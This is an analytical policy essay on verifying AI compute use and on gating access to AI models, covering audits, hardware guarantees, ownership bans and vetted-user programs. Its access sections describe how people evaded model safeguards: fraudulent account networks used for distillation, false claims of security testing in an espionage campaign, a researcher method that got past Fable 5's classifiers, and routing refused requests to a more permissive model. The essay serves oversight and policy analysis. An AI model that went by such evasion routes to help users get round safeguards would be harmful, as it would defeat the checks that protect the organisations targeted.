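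An auditor needs the model and the data to repeat the work, and these are often a company's most valuable secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose repeating the work in a data center that both sides trust, and call this "a tall order". For an ordinary export license, a commercial auditor under a confidentiality agreement might be enough, but a Chinese company would have good reason to refuse if the auditor reported to BIS.

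Re-running the declared work shows that it is real, but not that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart would therefore subtract the confirmed work from the cluster's total capacity. If a cluster can supply 5 million chip-hours in a quarter and the auditor can confirm 4.9 million, at most 100,000 are unaccounted for. That is far too little to train a leading model, but enough to run 100 chips for six weeks.

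### Hardware guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which a second processor beside the AI chip monitors the data going in and out and checks it against agreed rules on the auditor's behalf. A sealed enclosure protects both processor and chip, and in some versions destroys the chip if someone tries to open the enclosure.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that these processors issue receipts stating which data the chips processed and how. Receipts from many chips together could show how a company produced a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more private alternative, in which the processor only signs a certificate that the chip has followed a rule. The owner could show BIS the certificate without revealing the model or the data.

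In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed this kind of hardware among ideas without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years until enough chips have it. The second processor would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

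A simpler hardware measure would make secret training impractical instead of detecting it. Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than a chatbot sends in its answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but giving the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could then serve users but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The measure would suit a data center that has declared only inference, though 128 chips could still train a small model by themselves.

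### The type of computation and its purpose

Suppose two customers each train the same image-recognition model, one on chest X-rays and the other on aerial photographs of military vehicles. The chips do the same multiplications in the same order, and their power draw is nearly identical. Every detector described here would classify both jobs as training. Rahman and Tajdari present this inability to distinguish content as an advantage, because a cloud company can use their classifier without seeing its customers' data, but it also means the classifier can't check whether a customer is keeping a promise of civilian use.

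The older cases would have been no easier, because a modern classifier would label both the pollution models that Chelyabinsk-70 declared and simulations of nuclear weapons as "not AI".

Records of the data would help an auditor tell the X-rays from the vehicles, because the auditor could look at the pictures. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty might limit military AI through such checks, for example by restricting the use of weapons data in training. They add that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military purposes, whereas their methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Data can also be ambiguous. Photographs of trucks on a road could train a model for traffic planning or for targeting, and the same model might do both.

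Inference has the same problem. An army that uses a finished model to analyze satellite images is running inference, so a data center doing this work would comply with an inference-only declaration. If the operator can show every record and the auditor can repeat every calculation, they will agree on what the model computed, but they may still disagree about who used the output or why.

Checks on the type of computation are most useful when the rule depends on that type. BIS could license a data center on condition that it only runs inference, and an auditor would have some chance of enforcing that. The exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule also depends on the type of software, but none of the three classification studies tried to distinguish recommenders from other AI. A classifier may be able to, since recommenders spend much of their time looking up stored data about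 users and products, but someone would have to test it against customers who gain from being misclassified.

Even a well-enforced ban on training might not achieve what BIS wants. Developers increasingly improve models by having them produce many answers and then training on the best ones, so a large part of the work is inference. A customer could generate the answers on restricted chips in Malaysia and do the training on other chips in China. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that somebody can comply with a technical rule without achieving its purpose.

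Insiders may know what a computation is for, which a meter can't show. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification, and note that whistleblower programs need no new technology. They are unsure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project on 100 chips may need only a handful of engineers.

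## Declared identity and purpose in access to AI models

A company that runs an AI model for its customers can often read what they ask it to do, so it knows much more about the work than a chip seller does. Power measurements don't show whether a model is analysing chest X-rays or photographs of military vehicles, but the requests often do. The company may know less than a chip seller about the customer, who may have given only an email address and a credit card number, and it can't see how the answers are used. Some developers now ask certain users who they are and why they want a model's help. Most of the evidence on how well this works was published by two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI.

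### Excluding customers by ownership

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and OpenAI's products are unavailable there too, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic tried to prevent this by refusing access to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country, wherever the organization operates, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

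Anthropic's main reason for the exclusion was that the law in countries like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. Anthropic also worried that such companies would use Claude to develop competing models, so excluding them serves its commercial interests too.

Anthropic's ownership test resembles the BIS headquarters control for chips, but it is only a term in a private contract. It also excludes organizations below the 50 percent threshold if their ownership puts them under control from an unsupported country, which could include a company that a Chinese investor runs with a 40 percent stake. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to trace a customer's owners, which is as hard as it is for a cloud company that rents out chips, and someone who signs up as a private individual has no owners to trace.

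### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of evading its restrictions to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they used the answers for distillation, training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so Anthropic was objecting to the false accounts and unauthorized copying, not to distillation itself.

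The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that operate large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one took its place.

A single request usually looked harmless; a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. To find out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses and the technical data attached to requests. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

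Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often, but the campaigns continued. In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, Reuters reported. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily produce that many, which suggests why Anthropic has to look for links between accounts as well as for heavy users. The daily average for active accounts was probably higher, because not all of them are likely to have been in use for the whole period.

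Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives larger numbers. The table shows its counts and those from February.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
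| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Some of the growth may reflect better detection, but closing accounts clearly hadn't stopped the practice. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to the organization behind them so that it can act against them all at once. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail.

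In the Moonshot case, even an honest end user could not have made a correct declaration, because Moonshot's customers did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic thinks one of these customers, who was analyzing surveillance video of a single person, was probably affiliated with the Chinese army.

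### How the accused replied

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Fortune (2026) reported a counter-charge about the data Anthropic used to train its own models. That charge has no bearing on whether the accounts were false, though it may be a fair criticism of Anthropic.

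American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its new Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some AI researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

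A US government advisory in September was more specific, naming six companies and the models concerned. China also rejected it, but did not address the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

Anthropic's evidence deserves some caution because the company competes with the laboratories it accuses and has published summaries rather than the underlying account records. It is very likely right that thousands of linked accounts existed, since it can observe them directly. Its claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to establish, because an outsider would need to know how each laboratory trained its models and how well those models would have performed without Claude's answers.

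Anthropic has also asked the US government for help. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation on this scale. A laboratory that distills Claude receives only text, not a chip or a copy of the model.

### An espionage campaign presented as security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators had claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defenses. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

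Anthropic says in its full report that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led it to detect the operators. Over the next ten days, its staff worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities.

The operators only needed their false purpose to be believed until they got into a few systems. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone asking before then for proof of the supposed testing work, such as the written permission a security firm normally has from the client whose systems it tests. A developer could ask for that permission and contact the client independently, much as Nvidia tried to confirm the Thai customer. This would be far too slow for every question about computer security, but it is reasonable for a customer who wants to run thousands of operations against somebody else's network.

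### Why one request can serve defense or attack

Suppose someone gives a model the code of a program that hospitals use and asks it to find security flaws. The request and the best answer are the same whether that person works for a hospital and wants to repair the program or is a criminal who wants to break in.

Developers usually handle such requests by training classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. These classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as searches for security flaws, and some that are probably harmless. Blocking the last group provides a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier still doesn't reach anything dangerous.

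Amazon researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws anyway. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic can choose whether to miss more misuse or block more legitimate work, but it can't avoid both errors, because the text of a conversation often doesn't show the user's purpose.

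In biology, even the person requesting access may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's September report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of these researchers had filled in an end-use declaration, they would have unknowingly given the wrong purpose.

Anthropic describes five cases in which researchers in countries it doesn't serve used Claude for biology that could be applied to medicine or weapons. In one, its classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application made the research look civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further.

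In two other cases, researchers studied or redesigned toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but this was new research by specialists. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports, which is suspicious but might be ordinary scientific secrecy. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a specialist's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

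### Programs for vetted users

The best-documented program of this kind is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. It gives approved users access to models that refuse fewer security tasks, including GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for defensive work. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software.

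A company that applies to OpenAI for access must identify itself, name a contact person and describe what it wants to do. It must certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its answers are accurate and complete, and report any material change. A false or misleading answer is a material breach of contract. Someone then shows a government-issued identity document and provides basic company information. The terms allow only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes".

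This is effectively an end-use declaration, with claims about both identity and purpose. The identity check is stronger, because a passport can show that the applicant is a real person but not that they will attack only systems whose owners have consented. Users must give further evidence that they are genuine defenders to get higher levels of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

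OpenAI decides who gets access and can later, at its sole discretion, demand more documents, add conditions, or suspend a customer without a refund. The customer may not share its access with outsiders and must immediately report any suspected misuse. OpenAI may also restrict some capabilities where it cannot see what users are doing, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. This mainly concerns customers with "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store their conversations.

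The program has a separate tier for government work. Contractors can use this tier only to support an approved government mission or to protect infrastructure that a government has validated. They cannot use it for their own corporate security or commercial products.

Anthropic has been more selective with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It released the model only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. After a two-week suspension, the US government approved renewed access for a set of American organizations on June 26, 2026. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners at the end of that month.

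By the fall of 2026, vetted access had become an established way to release cybersecurity capabilities, though OpenAI's application form for companies still described it as a pilot. It was less settled in biology, where Anthropic was arguing for trusted-user programs in September and said other developers had taken similar steps. OpenAI's terms don't commit it to publishing how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users break the rules, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the vetting works.

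### Credentials, stated purpose and behavior

A developer can check a user's credentials, ask about the purpose, or watch what the account does. The table compares the three.

| Check | What it can establish | How a user can defeat it | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | Who the user or employer is | With a false identity or someone else's account | Before access |
| Stated purpose | Whether the planned work suits the user | By lying, or without meaning to if the user doesn't know the real purpose | Before access |
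| Behavior over time | What the account actually does | By spreading the activity over many accounts, or hiding it from the developer | After access |

Monitoring users' behavior has the best record in these cases, since it exposed both the fraudulent accounts and the espionage campaign. But Anthropic can only report the campaigns it found, so its publications are bound to make detection look more effective than it is. It also found these two late, after millions of exchanges in one case and several successful break-ins in the other.

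Credentials are useful mainly because they make a banned account harder to replace. A reseller can create thousands of email addresses for almost nothing, but recruiting thousands of people with valid passports costs more. Even so, the operator of a platform that served the virus researchers returned within days of a ban and later used subscriptions under new identities. Criminals can also take over the account of a customer that has already passed the checks. Anthropic describes an attacker who used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

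A stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, but it gives the developer something to compare with later behavior. If a hospital says it will test its own network and its account then starts examining a foreign bank, the developer can see the mismatch without guessing what the hospital intended. The comparison works best when the declaration is specific, such as a list of the systems to be tested, because almost anything the account did would be compatible with "defensive security research."

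### The order to exclude foreign nationals

The US government briefly made nationality a condition of access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after their release, it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

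Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government had imposed the controls after learning of the Amazon researchers' method. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

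The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Nationality is one of the easier claims to verify, since most people can get a passport. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect their passports before an order arrived. Nationality would also be a poor guide to risk, because the check would let in an American criminal but exclude a Canadian hospital's security team.

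### The control on model weights

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the first US export control on the weights of advanced AI models. The control covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The cluster that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would need roughly 500 days to perform that many, on the same assumptions as before. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips, and modified versions of them.

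Weights are files, so a customer can train a model in one country and copy it to another without shipping anything. The rule therefore added a red flag for cloud companies that helped train such a model for a customer from outside a short list of allied countries. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a license where one was required, or tell the customer to do so. The customer's answer would have been another declaration that the company could hardly verify, because it can't follow a file after the customer downloads it.

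Nobody found out how this would work in practice, since BIS never enforced the rule.

### Weights that anyone can download

The rule exempted published weights, and an end-use declaration probably couldn't work for them. A person who downloads a model can run it on their own computer without an account. The developer doesn't see the requests, can't ask what they are for and can't cut off access. Meta's license for Llama forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers adapted the model anyway.

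Published models also limit what vetting can achieve for other models. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Refusing that help to an unvetted user achieves little if the user can get it from another model. The operator of the platform for virus researchers had set it up to automatically send requests to a more permissive model when Claude would refuse them.

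Vetting is therefore most useful for abilities that no freely available model has yet. Freely available models may catch up quickly. China's commerce ministry, which has an interest in saying so, describes the interval between American and Chinese releases as "extremely short". A few months could still be enough for defenders to find and fix many of the flaws that a new model can discover.

Published weights let honest users keep their data to themselves and use a model without depending on a developer's permission. According to the ministry, nearly 200 American startups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. But any check on dangerous abilities has to happen before publication, because a developer can later publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

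### Objections to vetting users

Vetting and monitoring require users to give up some privacy. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledged that the change had a real downside with customers. A bank that asks a model to examine its network shows the developer where it is vulnerable. The Moonshot investigation showed how much a developer can see, since the forwarded requests included internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies.

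A developer can reduce the intrusion by demanding identity documents only for the riskiest capabilities, deleting records after a fixed period and limiting which employees can read them. These steps can't remove the conflict completely, because a zero data retention service that protects a bank's secrets can also hide misuse of a model. Anthropic found that the platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide what its customers were asking.

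Vetting may also exclude independent researchers, who often find flaws that companies miss but may have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI's terms for companies also make access harder for small firms. A customer that breaks the program's rules must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, without the usual limit. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a two-person consultancy.

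Individuals can apply to OpenAI through a separate identity check, and Anthropic has a program for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards. These measures are useful, but they don't help a capable researcher in a country the developer refuses to serve. Researchers who want to criticize a developer may also hesitate to depend on it for access, particularly if it can withdraw that access at its sole discretion.

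The companies' power over access is probably the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic's ownership rule keeps out both potential spies and competitors, and a rejected customer can't easily tell which concern led to the rejection. Developers can reply that they know their models best and can act within hours. Leaving the decision to the government would not necessarily make it fairer, as the June order showed. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

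Outside testing is one modest check on the companies. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI gave the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could assess its abilities and safeguards. This testing does not help applicants whom OpenAI turns down. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would help them more, although the person hearing the appeal would have to see the confidential evidence behind the refusal.
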